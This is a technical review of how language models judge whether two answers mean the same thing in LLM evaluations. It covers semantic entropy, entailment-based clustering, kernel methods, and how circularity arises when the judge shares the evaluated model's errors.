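# Circularity when language models judge sameness of meaning in evaluations of language models

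## Why evaluations need a judgement of sameness, and what makes it circular

To evaluate a language model, researchers score its replies to a set of questions. Multiple-choice replies are easy to score because a program only has to read off a letter. A free-form answer can be worded in many ways, so someone has to decide whether a given wording counts as the right answer, or whether two answers mean the same thing. People can do this, but slowly. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), human graders took more than a minute per response on average.

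Most evaluations use a program to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. This program, the *equivalence judge* (the judge, for short), is often a second language model and sometimes the same model that is being tested, the *evaluated model*. Scores can be wrong when the judge and the evaluated model make errors on the same questions. If both have learned the same falsehood, the judge can mark it correct, and the score then overstates how good the evaluated model is.

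### One question, four answers

The stock example in this literature is "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris" as the reference answer, the one the dataset's makers recorded as correct. The older way to grade replies compares words. *BOS Summary* (2026) still follows the usual procedure on one benchmark, which is to put both texts into lower case, then strip punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and surplus spaces. Exact match gives 1 if the resulting texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Precision P is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reply, recall R is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

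| Answer | After normalising | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | paris | 1 | 1.00 |
| It's Paris | its paris | 0 | 0.67 |
| France's capital is Paris | frances capital is paris | 0 | 0.40 |
| Rome | rome | 0 | 0.00 |

Exact match marks two right answers wrong, along with "Rome". F1 ranks the answers correctly, but it needs a cut-off, and at 0.5 (a common choice) the third answer fails. Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose the reference had been the full sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Then "The capital of France is Rome" shares four of its five words, not counting "The", and scores 0.80, while "Paris" alone scores 0.33, so no cut-off can accept the right answer and reject the wrong one.

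The same thing happens outside geography. *MDK12-Bench* (2025) points out that exact matching rejects "Obama" where the reference has "Barack Obama", and the string rule that *Auditing the Judge* (2026) applies to a set of mathematics problems treats the fraction 1/2 and the decimal 0.5 as different answers. Word matching therefore partly measures form, which is the reason *SanSi* (2026) gives for having a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, do its grading in October 2026. That grader passed all 9,144 answers that matched the reference exactly and failed all 499 answers that the researchers had moved to a different question. Both kinds of answer are easy to grade, though, and a model is needed only for the answers that fall between them.

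### Sameness as a relation

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, described the relation that a judge of sameness should compute. Two texts are semantically equivalent when they mean the same thing. This relation is reflexive (every answer means the same as itself), symmetric (if "Paris" matches "It's Paris", then "It's Paris" matches "Paris") and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). Because it has these properties, it divides a set of answers into groups that don't overlap, one for each meaning. Here the groups are the three Paris answers and "Rome". Equivalence is always relative to a question, because "Paris" states nothing without one.

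In practice, a judge's matches may not be transitive. One rule in the comparison prompt of *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) treats two answers as matching if one is a subset of the other, provided that the question doesn't ask for a particular number of items and the answers don't contradict each other. If the question asks for some countries that border France, "Spain" and "Italy" each match "Spain and Italy" under that rule, but nothing makes them match each other. How the answers are grouped then depends on which pair the program compares first.

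Kuhn and colleagues used entailment to turn sameness of meaning into something a program can check. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts mean the same if each entails the other. One direction is not enough, because "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris", but "Paris" does not entail "Paris, on the Seine".

Either a natural language inference (NLI) model or a prompted general-purpose language model does the checking. An NLI model is trained on labelled examples to classify a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Kuhn and colleagues used one called DeBERTa-large, which is tiny by current standards. They joined the question to each answer, ran the pair through the model in both directions, and counted the answers as equivalent only if both runs returned entailment. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic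 entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues instead gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked for one of the same three labels. Other prompts ask directly whether two answers are equivalent. The one in *CorpusQA* (2026) also tells the model not to try to solve the original problem.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes prompted judges as also rating qualities such as relevance, coherence and instruction following. Judging sameness of meaning is a narrower task, and much of the evidence about judges in general doesn't automatically apply to it.

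### Three places where the judgement enters

The first use of a sameness judgement is to compare a model's sampled answers with each other. Researchers ask a model the same question, say, ten times, and the judge groups the answers by meaning. If the answers have many different meanings, the model is probably guessing. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning rather than wording, so it depends entirely on this grouping and uses no reference answer.

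The second judgement of sameness is between an answer and its reference. The judge acts as a *grader* and marks each answer right or wrong, and the share marked right is the evaluated model's accuracy.

The third place is the test of an uncertainty score, a number that should be high when the model is likely to be wrong. Researchers need to know which answers were wrong to test the score, and they usually get these *correctness labels* from a grader. The grader makes the same comparison as in ordinary grading, but an error now distorts the evaluation of the score as well as that of the model.

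All three can occur in one paper. Farquhar and colleagues grouped sampled answers with GPT-3.5, had GPT-4 compare answers with references, and used GPT-4's marks to test the scores derived from the grouping. Automated labels are now the norm. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used an automated method to judge correctness. Only 14 of the 61 checked that method against human judgements. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which did make such a check, compared its automated labels with a person's labels on 50 outputs per model for each type of question and found 98% to 100% agreement, so automated labels can be very good on short factual questions.

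### Two numbers: AUROC and Cohen's kappa

The usual measure of an uncertainty score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. (Kuhn and colleagues' paper swaps right and wrong in its definition, evidently by mistake.) Suppose a model gives two right answers, with uncertainty scores of 0.1 and 0.4, and two wrong ones, with scores of 0.3 and 0.9. Of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong answer has the higher score in all but one (0.4 and 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.75.

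Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each rater kept their overall rate of "correct" marks but handed them out at random. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), on legal question answering, compares a model grader with human raters. Both marked 61.2% of answers correct and both marked 27.1% incorrect, which is 88.3% agreement. The grader alone accepted another 0.9%, and the humans alone another 10.8%. So the grader accepted 62.1% in total and the humans 72.0%, and chance agreement is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or about 0.553. Kappa works out at (0.883 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553), about 0.74.

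A kappa of 1 is rarely the right target, because people also disagree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where the task was to spot violations of a rubric, the judge reached a kappa of 0.71 with human annotators, who reached 0.76 among themselves. Kappa also does not reflect the direction of errors. The legal grader was too strict, but swapping the 0.9% and the 10.8% would make it far too lenient without changing its kappa.

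### What circularity is

A result is circular to the extent that the judge's errors depend on the errors of the model it evaluates. A judge can make many errors without making the result circular. Suppose model A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 820, and the judge accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong answers from either model. The measured scores are 850 and 865, which are too high but in the right order. Now suppose the judge has learned the same falsehoods as model A, so it still accepts a quarter of A's wrong answers but only one in twenty of B's. The scores become 850 and 829, which ranks A above B even though A answered fewer questions correctly.

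*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the same point for uncertainty scores. If the errors in the correctness labels are independent of the uncertainty score, AUROC may fall towards 0.5, but no score gains a systematic advantage over another. If the errors correlate with the score, the comparison is skewed. In the example of four answers above, if the judge accepts the wrong answer with uncertainty 0.3, about which the model was fairly confident, AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1. If it instead accepts the wrong answer with uncertainty 0.9, AUROC falls to 0.33. A judge that shares the evaluated model's confident mistakes will tend to make the first kind of error, which inflates the score's AUROC.

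Other papers define circularity by how it arises. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), which is about search systems, describes it as a feedback loop in which the evaluator's assumptions and the system's design reinforce each other. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) uses "circular judgments" for a model scoring text that it generated, and notes that this can happen by accident, through a shared underlying model or a similar prompt. These definitions are useful for deciding where to look for circularity. The advantage of dependence between errors is that researchers can measure it and it comes in degrees.

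The clearest case of circularity is when the same model is part of a system and also grades it. Dietz and colleagues took the systems submitted to a 2024 retrieval competition, re-ordered their results with a language-model grader called Umbrela, and then scored the re-ordered results with Umbrela too. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a ranking measure, but the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under human assessment. The re-ordering had improved the systems by human standards, so the mistake was only in using Umbrela to score the results.

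Using a judge from the same family as the model it grades is one step removed from self-grading. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) has GPT-4o grade GPT-4.1-mini "to avoid self-grading". These are different models, but both come from OpenAI. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes the risk that a GPT judge will give high marks to GPT-written clinical text with errors that the whole family fails to recognise.

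Using a judge from a different developer helps but doesn't guarantee independence. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for evaluation alone, but concede that overlapping training data could still preserve the bias. Research summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) links judges' preference for their own text to how familiar the text is, as well as to who made the model. For judgements of sameness, though, shared factual errors probably matter more than a preference for familiar text. The only way to find out how many such errors two models share is to measure them.

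Some evaluations validate their judge only against another model. *Query Your Way Out* (2026) replaced its judge, DeepSeek V3, with Claude Sonnet 4. Success rates mostly rose, and the order of the evaluated models stayed much the same. *Omni-Persona* (2026) checked GPT-5.4-mini against GPT-5.6-sol, a newer model of the same family. *Mind the Gap* (2026) was more careful, checking Claude Sonnet 4.6 against GPT-4o, which was also among the evaluated models (84.2% agreement, kappa 0.675), and separately against a DeepSeek model that had played no other part in the study. Such checks can show that a ranking doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but they can't expose a mistake that both judges make, because the judges' agreement then looks like validation.

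Human labels remove the circularity, but they are expensive. *Debiasing* methods use a few human labels to correct a large number of model judgements. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no such method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

### Why using one model twice need not do harm

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) takes the strictest view, arguing that when one language model judges the output of another, the justification is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor calibration can remove the circularity. If this were entirely true, there would be little point in measuring anything.

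Judging whether two answers match can be very different from judging whether an answer is correct. Seeing that "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" agree takes no knowledge of France. A model that would answer "Rome" can still recognise that they agree, and that "Rome" doesn't match a reference of "Paris". Chandak and colleagues tested both tasks on mathematics problems. When DeepSeek V3 judged correctness without a reference, it reached 0.72 on Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure of agreement much like kappa. When it was given the reference and asked only whether the answer matched, it reached 0.98. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller, reached 0.97 at matching. They found no sign that the matching models favoured their own answers, although they didn't test answers written to fool the matcher.

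The reference matters here because it brings in information from outside the model. Grouping sampled answers involves no reference, so the strict view is more convincing there. Comparing isn't always the easier task, either. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for any graph (a network of points and links) containing a cycle. Deciding whether an answer is the same graph as the reference, under a different labelling, can be much harder than the simple check for a cycle.

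*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects more generally that even if comparison is easier than generation, the two abilities are probably correlated, so a model that is weak at a task may also judge it poorly. This is clearly true of some answers. If the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*, the reference is "Mary Ann Evans" and the answer is "George Eliot", a judge that doesn't know the pen name can't match the two, because nothing in the wording connects them.

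## How semantic entropy groups answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues, including all three original authors, revised it for their 2024 paper in *Nature*.

The score is meant to catch what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes give the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D). A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a low score, and Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to detect that kind of error.

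### Sampling and grouping

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Drawing tokens at random from these probabilities gives different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, because higher settings gave more varied but less accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and excluded very unlikely tokens. Both groups settled on about ten answers per question, and Kuhn and colleagues found no significant gain from using more, up to 20.

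Farquhar and colleagues also drew an eleventh answer at a temperature of 0.1 to estimate the model's best answer. The grader marks only this answer as right or wrong, so the test is whether disagreement among the other ten predicts that it is wrong.

The grouping algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of each existing cluster. For each comparison the judge sees the question and decides whether the old answer entails the new one, and whether the new one entails the old one.
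3. If both verdicts are "entailment", add the new answer to that cluster. If no cluster matches, start a new one.
4. Repeat until every answer has a cluster.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an assignment. Grouping ten answers takes at most 45 comparisons (90 verdicts from the judge), and only nine if all the answers match. Comparing an answer with a single member of each cluster is safe only if the judge's matches are transitive. Kuhn and colleagues conceded that the matches sometimes aren't transitive, but noticed no problem when they inspected the results.

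### From clusters to a number

Let $x$ be the question, $s$ an answer and $p(s \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives that answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum over all the answers that express it, and semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy of those sums:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

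The entropy is zero if every answer has the same meaning. For a given number of meanings, it is highest when they are all equally likely.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrated this with a question about the capital of France. Suppose the model generates "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1.

| | Groups | Calculation (natural logarithms) | Entropy |
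|---|---|---|---|
| Over wordings | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.35 + 0.37 + 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Over meanings | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.09 + 0.23 | 0.33 |

Most of the apparent uncertainty was about whether to write "It's". The score drops from 0.94 to 0.33 only because the judge counted "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer.

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so researchers have to estimate the entropy from the sample. Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 formula averaged $-\log p(C_i \mid x)$ over the clusters $C_i$, giving each cluster equal weight. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, pointed out that this isn't a proper estimator. The formula would be valid if one could draw clusters at random according to their probabilities, but one can only draw answers. In the Paris example, it gives (0.11 +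 2.30)/2, or about 1.20, even though the entropy of two meanings can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

The 2024 version weights each cluster by its estimated probability, after rescaling the estimates to add up to one:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) \approx -\sum_{i} P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

The rescaling is necessary partly because Farquhar and colleagues correct for length. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so length alone lowers it. To correct for this, they average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them. Without rescaling, the cluster "probabilities" could then exceed one. They note that the length correction has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification.

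Some companies don't reveal token probabilities, and when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments GPT-4 did not expose them. For such models they proposed *discrete semantic entropy*, which only counts answers. If $n_i$ of the $M$ sampled answers are in cluster $i$, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{discrete}}(x) = -\sum_{i} \frac{n_i}{M}\,\log\frac{n_i}{M}$$

Nine answers that mean Paris and one that means London again give a score of 0.33. With ten answers, the score ranges from 0, when all mean the same thing, to 2.30, when no two do. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well as the one that uses probabilities.

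The number of clusters is an even cruder score. For the largest model that Kuhn and colleagues tested, it had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, against 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was larger on CoQA, where the model answers from a passage (0.66 against 0.77). So on TriviaQA at least, most of the predictive power came from the grouping alone.

### Strict and loose rules

Researchers have used several rules under the name "bidirectional entailment". Kuhn and colleagues' rule is strict, since both verdicts must be "entailment". Farquhar and colleagues kept this rule for one-sentence answers and used GPT-3.5 as the judge. They also considered DeBERTa and other language models, and said they chose GPT-3.5 because its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters and it led to good detection of confabulations.

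The researchers handled longer texts differently. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and a language model broke the biographies into 150 factual claims. The researchers checked the claims by hand and found 45 to be wrong. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. The judge then sorted the new answers and the original claim into groups by meaning, and the claim's score was the average entropy over its six questions.

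The judge here was DeBERTa, the small NLI model from the 2023 paper, with a looser rule that matched two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Farquhar and colleagues explained that DeBERTa recognised somewhat fewer matches than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and that they chose it because it gave a higher AUROC on training data.

The program skipped the judge when more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", and set the entropy to its maximum instead. GPT-4 often declined to answer, and several refusals could otherwise have formed one large cluster and made the model look confident.

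The difference between the strict and loose rules matters whenever one answer is more specific than another. Farquhar and colleagues describe asking a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. Their strict rule put these in separate clusters and wrongly flagged a confabulation. The loose rule would merge them, because the full date entails the year.

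The loose rule also makes the result depend more on the order of the answers. Suppose a model gives three answers, "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, both full dates match it, so all three answers form one cluster and the discrete entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" matches it but "3 March 1998" doesn't, so there are two clusters and the entropy is 0.64.

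*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) uses a third rule. It describes its grouping as following Kuhn and colleagues' algorithm, but merges two answers if the NLI model gives entailment a higher probability than contradiction in both directions. A pair with probabilities of 0.10 for entailment, 0.85 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction in both directions would be merged. The term "semantic clusters" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers that use the same NLI model.

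### What a judge chosen by its AUROC measures

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of model and question set, using six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for naive entropy, which is computed over wordings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states gave 0.687. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But semantic and naive entropy start from the same sampled answers, so the gap of about 0.10 between them is a reasonable indication of how much grouping by meaning contributed.

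This result is good evidence that the score predicts errors, but weaker evidence that it measures variation in meaning, particularly where the researchers chose the judge by its AUROC. A judge gets a high AUROC when its groupings produce low entropy for correct answers and high entropy for wrong ones, which can happen even if the judge is wrong about which answers mean the same thing.

In a made-up example, a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right, with its answers split evenly between "1998" and "1 October 1998". It gets the second wrong, with its answers split seven to three between two names. The strict rule gives entropies of 0.69 and 0.61, so the right answer looks more uncertain than the wrong one and the AUROC is 0. The loose rule gives 0 and 0.61, for an AUROC of 1. Anyone choosing a rule by AUROC would pick the loose one, even though a year and a full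 date don't mean the same thing under the method's original definition.

The loose rule is defensible here. Someone who asks when a service launched may well be satisfied with the year, and sameness for the purpose of answering a question is arguably the more useful notion. But a judge that merged answers for bad reasons could also score well on AUROC. For example, a judge might tend to merge answers about famous people and split answers about obscure ones. Models make fewer mistakes about famous people, so this judge could score well while being useless at telling whether two answers match.

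I​n the *Nature* paper the damage is probably limited. The researchers were choosing among a handful of judges and rules, which leaves little room for overfitting, and people had labelled the biography claims, so that choice didn't rest on a model's marks. For the sentence-length answers they compared GPT-3.5 with human raters directly, which is the right kind of evidence for a claim about meaning. (The detection results that also counted in its favour did rely on a model, since GPT-4 supplied the correctness labels.)

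Semantic entropy is called unsupervised because it needs no examples of right and wrong answers. This is true of the calculation, but the judge for the biographies was chosen using such examples. Someone who applies the same judge and rule to, say, legal questions is assuming that a choice that worked for biographies will also work there.

### An operator and an aggregator

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, split methods of this kind into two parts. The *operator* $s$ compares two answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ to a question $x$, and the results for all pairs fill a table, or matrix, $S$. The *aggregator* $F$ turns the matrix into one uncertainty score $U$:

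$$S_{ij} = s(y_i, y_j \mid x), \qquad U = F(S)$$

In semantic entropy, the operator is the equivalence judge and its matching rule. The aggregator forms the clusters and computes the entropy from them and the answers' probabilities. Discrete semantic entropy uses the same operator with a slightly different aggregator.

The split is useful because many apparently different methods share an operator. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts semantic entropy, its discrete version and two graph-based methods in one family. The graph-based methods replace hard clusters with degrees of similarity, but they originally relied on judgments from the same kind of DeBERTa model that Kuhn and colleagues had used.

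Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, start from the complaint that semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as being just as different as "apple" and "house". Their method builds a graph with one node per answer. Each NLI verdict adds to the weight of the link between two answers: 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, summed over both directions. If $W$ is the matrix of weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each answer's total weight, then $L = D - W$ is the *graph Laplacian*. The method then computes

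$$K = e^{-tL}, \qquad \mathrm{KLE}(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

where $K$ is a matrix of similarities called the heat kernel, $t$ controls how far similarity spreads through the graph, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$ after rescaling so that they add up to one. This quantity is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable kernel, with one block per cluster, gives exactly the semantic entropy, so the older score is a special case.

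With only two answers, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The table compares the result at $t = 1$ with discrete semantic entropy under the strict and loose rules.

| NLI verdicts in the two directions | Link weight | Strict rule | Loose rule | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment, entailment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| entailment, neutral | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.19 |
| neutral, neutral | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
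| contradiction, contradiction | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The kernel method handles the second row (the year and the full date) more sensibly than either hard rule, because its softer aggregation reduces the effect of an uncertain verdict. But every number in a row is computed from the verdicts in its first column, so the method can't correct a verdict that is confidently wrong. If the NLI model labels two matching answers as contradictory in both directions, all three methods return 0.69.

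Nikitin and colleagues compared the methods on 60 combinations of models and datasets, and kernel language entropy beat semantic entropy more often than not. For the largest LLaMA 2 model on TriviaQA, for example, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Both methods used the same NLI model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the aggregator fairly well and shows that the choice of aggregator affects performance.

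Lin and colleagues had earlier proposed a *spectral* method, which works directly with the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the graph's normalised Laplacian and sums $\max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$ over them. If links are either present or absent, the sum is the number of separate groups of linked answers. With graded links, it is a continuous estimate of the number of meanings, ranging from 1, when all answers fully match, up to the number of answers. Their motivating example is the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god, where the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different.

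They also argue that the judge can be much smaller than the evaluated model because it doesn't need the same knowledge, although relating "Olympia" to "Greece" in their example requires some knowledge of geography.

Some variants replace the NLI model. *CSS* (2024) keeps the graph calculations but compares answers with the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Other methods take the cosine similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each answer. Some of these embeddings come from the evaluated model's own internal states, so the model judges whether its own answers are equivalent. If it represents two different people almost identically, answers that name them will be scored as similar. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026), a kernel method, applies von Neumann entropy to alternative tokens instead of whole answers, but it still needs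 judgments about which tokens contradict each other.

### How much depends on the operator

Hoche and colleagues argue that the operator limits these methods more than anything else. They trained a replacement and inserted it into existing methods without changing the aggregators. Across 18 combinations of small open models and datasets, some with questions about images, the average AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726 for semantic entropy and from 0.677 to 0.756 for kernel language entropy with the heat kernel. The new operator improved performance in 120 of 126 comparisons covering all the methods they tried.

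In their results, changing the aggregator also helped. With the same NLI model, moving from semantic entropy to the better of two kernel methods raised the AUROC by 0.072, from 0.610 to 0.682. Replacing the operator in that kernel method added another 0.074. So the operator matters more for hard clusters, where one wrong verdict can split a group, while for kernel methods the two gains are about equal. Farquhar and colleagues had reported only limited gains from switching between existing judges. Hoche and colleagues attribute this to all of those judges being poorly suited to the task.

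Training the new operator brings back circularity in another form. The training data had no human labels for whether two answers match. Instead, a language model from the Qwen family judged whether sampled answers were correct by comparing them with reference answers. Training then pulled pairs of correct answers together and pushed correct and incorrect answers apart. This assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which fails for a question such as "Name a country that borders France". The operator can also learn the grader's mistakes. If the grader accepts a wrong answer, training teaches the operator to treat that answer as equivalent to the right one.

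As precautions, Hoche and colleagues trained on questions from a dataset that they didn't use for evaluation, and they took the correctness labels for the final test from a LLaMA model rather than the Qwen model. They also chose not to tune the similarity threshold above which two answers count as a match. They fixed it at 0.5, which gave discrete semantic entropy an AUROC of 0.724, although 0.7 would have given 0.751. They reasoned that choosing the better threshold after seeing the test results would have made the operator depend on the evaluation that was supposed to test it.

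## Where the grouping of answers goes wrong

A judge can make two kinds of mistake when it groups answers. A *false merge* puts answers with different meanings into one cluster, which hides uncertainty. A *false split* spreads answers with the same meaning across several clusters, which makes the model look more uncertain than it is.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and six of the answers mean one thing while the other four mean another.

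| Grouping | Cluster sizes | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 4 | 0.67 |
| False merge of the two meanings | 10 | 0 |
| False split of the six | 3, 3, 4 | 1.09 |
| Two of the six in the wrong cluster | 4, 6 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the judge has made both mistakes and they cancel out, so the entropy is right even though the grouping is wrong. A plausible score is therefore no evidence that the judge grouped the answers properly.

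A simple rule gives the size of each error. If a cluster holds a share $p$ of all the answers, and the judge splits it into parts that hold shares $q_1, q_2, \dots$ of that cluster, the entropy rises by

$$\Delta = p \times \Big(-\sum_j q_j \log q_j\Big)$$

Splitting the six answers into three and three adds 0.6 × 0.69, or 0.42, to the entropy. A false merge lowers the entropy by the same expression, where $p$ is now the share of the merged cluster. Merging two stray answers out of ten lowers it by only 0.14, but merging two large clusters can reduce it to zero.

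A judge that rarely errs on pairs of answers will still make frequent errors in grouping them. Suppose all ten answers mean the same thing, and the judge misses a true match 5% of the time. The greedy algorithm compares each of the nine later answers with the first one. If the misses are independent, the chance that all nine match is 0.95⁹, or 63%. More than a third of the questions that the model answered consistently would therefore get at least one false split. Splitting off a single answer raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33.

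### Same fact, different form

NLI models are prone to false splits because entailment depends on how much detail an answer includes. A model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* might answer "Charles Darwin" one time and "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859" another time. The shorter answer doesn't entail the date, so the strict rule puts the two in different clusters even though both name Darwin.

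For each of 1,000 questions, Hoche and colleagues sampled twenty answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, kept those that another language model had marked correct, and paired the shortest with the longest. The NLI model's entailment probability for these pairs, averaged over both directions, was only 0.29.

They blame the extra detail, which blocks entailment in one direction, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the longer answer reliably entailed the shorter one, the average over the two directions would be at least 0.5. An average of 0.29 means that in many pairs the NLI model didn't clearly detect entailment in either direction. The loose rule, which requires only one entailment, would still split those pairs.

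Part of the problem is probably that short answers are often fragments, whereas NLI models learn from complete sentences written by people. In a separate test, Hoche and colleagues paired 1,000 correct answers, such as "The capital of France is Paris", with the dataset's reference answer, which is usually a bare name. The NLI model gave these pairs an average score of 0.27, even though most people would match them easily.

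These figures show that an NLI model can fail badly on answers that differ only in form. They don't measure the error rate on ordinary pairs, because the shortest and longest of twenty answers are an extreme case and the researchers assumed that two correct answers to a question always mean the same thing.

Differences in precision are harder to classify as errors. In the BSkyB example, semantic entropy raised a false alarm over the launch date. Naive entropy, which doesn't group answers, did not, so the grouping made the score worse. Farquhar and colleagues note that separating answers that give the day from those that give only the year would be correct in some contexts, though probably not in this one.

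Whether two answers mean the same thing can depend on the question. "1998" and "1 October 1998" give the same answer if the question asks for the year of a launch, but "1998" doesn't answer a question about the day. A judge that sees only the two answers can't tell these cases apart. When Hoche and colleagues retrained their operator without the question, its average AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742, with losses of between 0.006 and 0.026 across the combinations of model and dataset. So including the question helps, but only a little on these datasets. This makes sense, since all the answers in a group respond to the same question and most of them can be compared without it.

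### Same wording, different fact

Methods that compare embeddings tend to group together answers that differ in meaning. A sentence's embedding reflects its topic and wording as well as the fact it states, and two answers to the same question usually share both topic and wording.

Hoche and colleagues had a language model replace only the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers with a plausible wrong one. For example, it replaced Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace in "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin and published in 1859." A general-purpose sentence encoder gave the contradictory pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.91, out of a maximum of 1.

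A high score for contradictory answers proves little on its own. If an encoder gave 0.91 to contradictory answers and 0.98 to matching ones, a cut-off between the two would work. But the same encoder gave an average of only 0.36 to the pairs of a full sentence and a bare name. On pairs like these, it ranks false matches above true ones, so a cut-off low enough to match "Paris" with "The capital of France is Paris" would also match Darwin with Wallace.

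The evaluated model's own internal states have a similar weakness. To test this, the researchers looked for questions to which the Llama model had given one right and one wrong answer ending in the same four words, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". They found 491 such pairs, according to the paper's appendix, although the main text gives 1,000 for every test. The two answers' representations at the last word had an average similarity of 0.87, because the shared ending affects them much more than the name that makes one answer wrong.

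In this case, a model compares its own answers badly because their representations look alike, not because of a shared false belief. The representations can look alike even without the belief that Nicholson played the part. An unrelated encoder makes much the same mistake, so switching to a different model wouldn't fix it.

The table puts the four tests together, along with the scores of the operator that Hoche and colleagues trained to replace the existing ones.

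| Pairs | Same meaning? | Existing operator | Trained operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact changed, wording kept | No | Sentence encoder: 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answer, same last four words | No | Hidden states: 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answer | Yes | NLI model: 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and bare reference | Yes | NLI model: 0.27; sentence encoder: 0.36 | 0.57 |

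The trained operator's averages all fall on the right side of its 0.5 cut-off, but two of them, 0.45 and 0.57, are so close to it that many individual pairs presumably fall on the wrong side. The tests also favour this operator, because its training and test pairs came from different parts of the same question set and from answers by the same Llama model.

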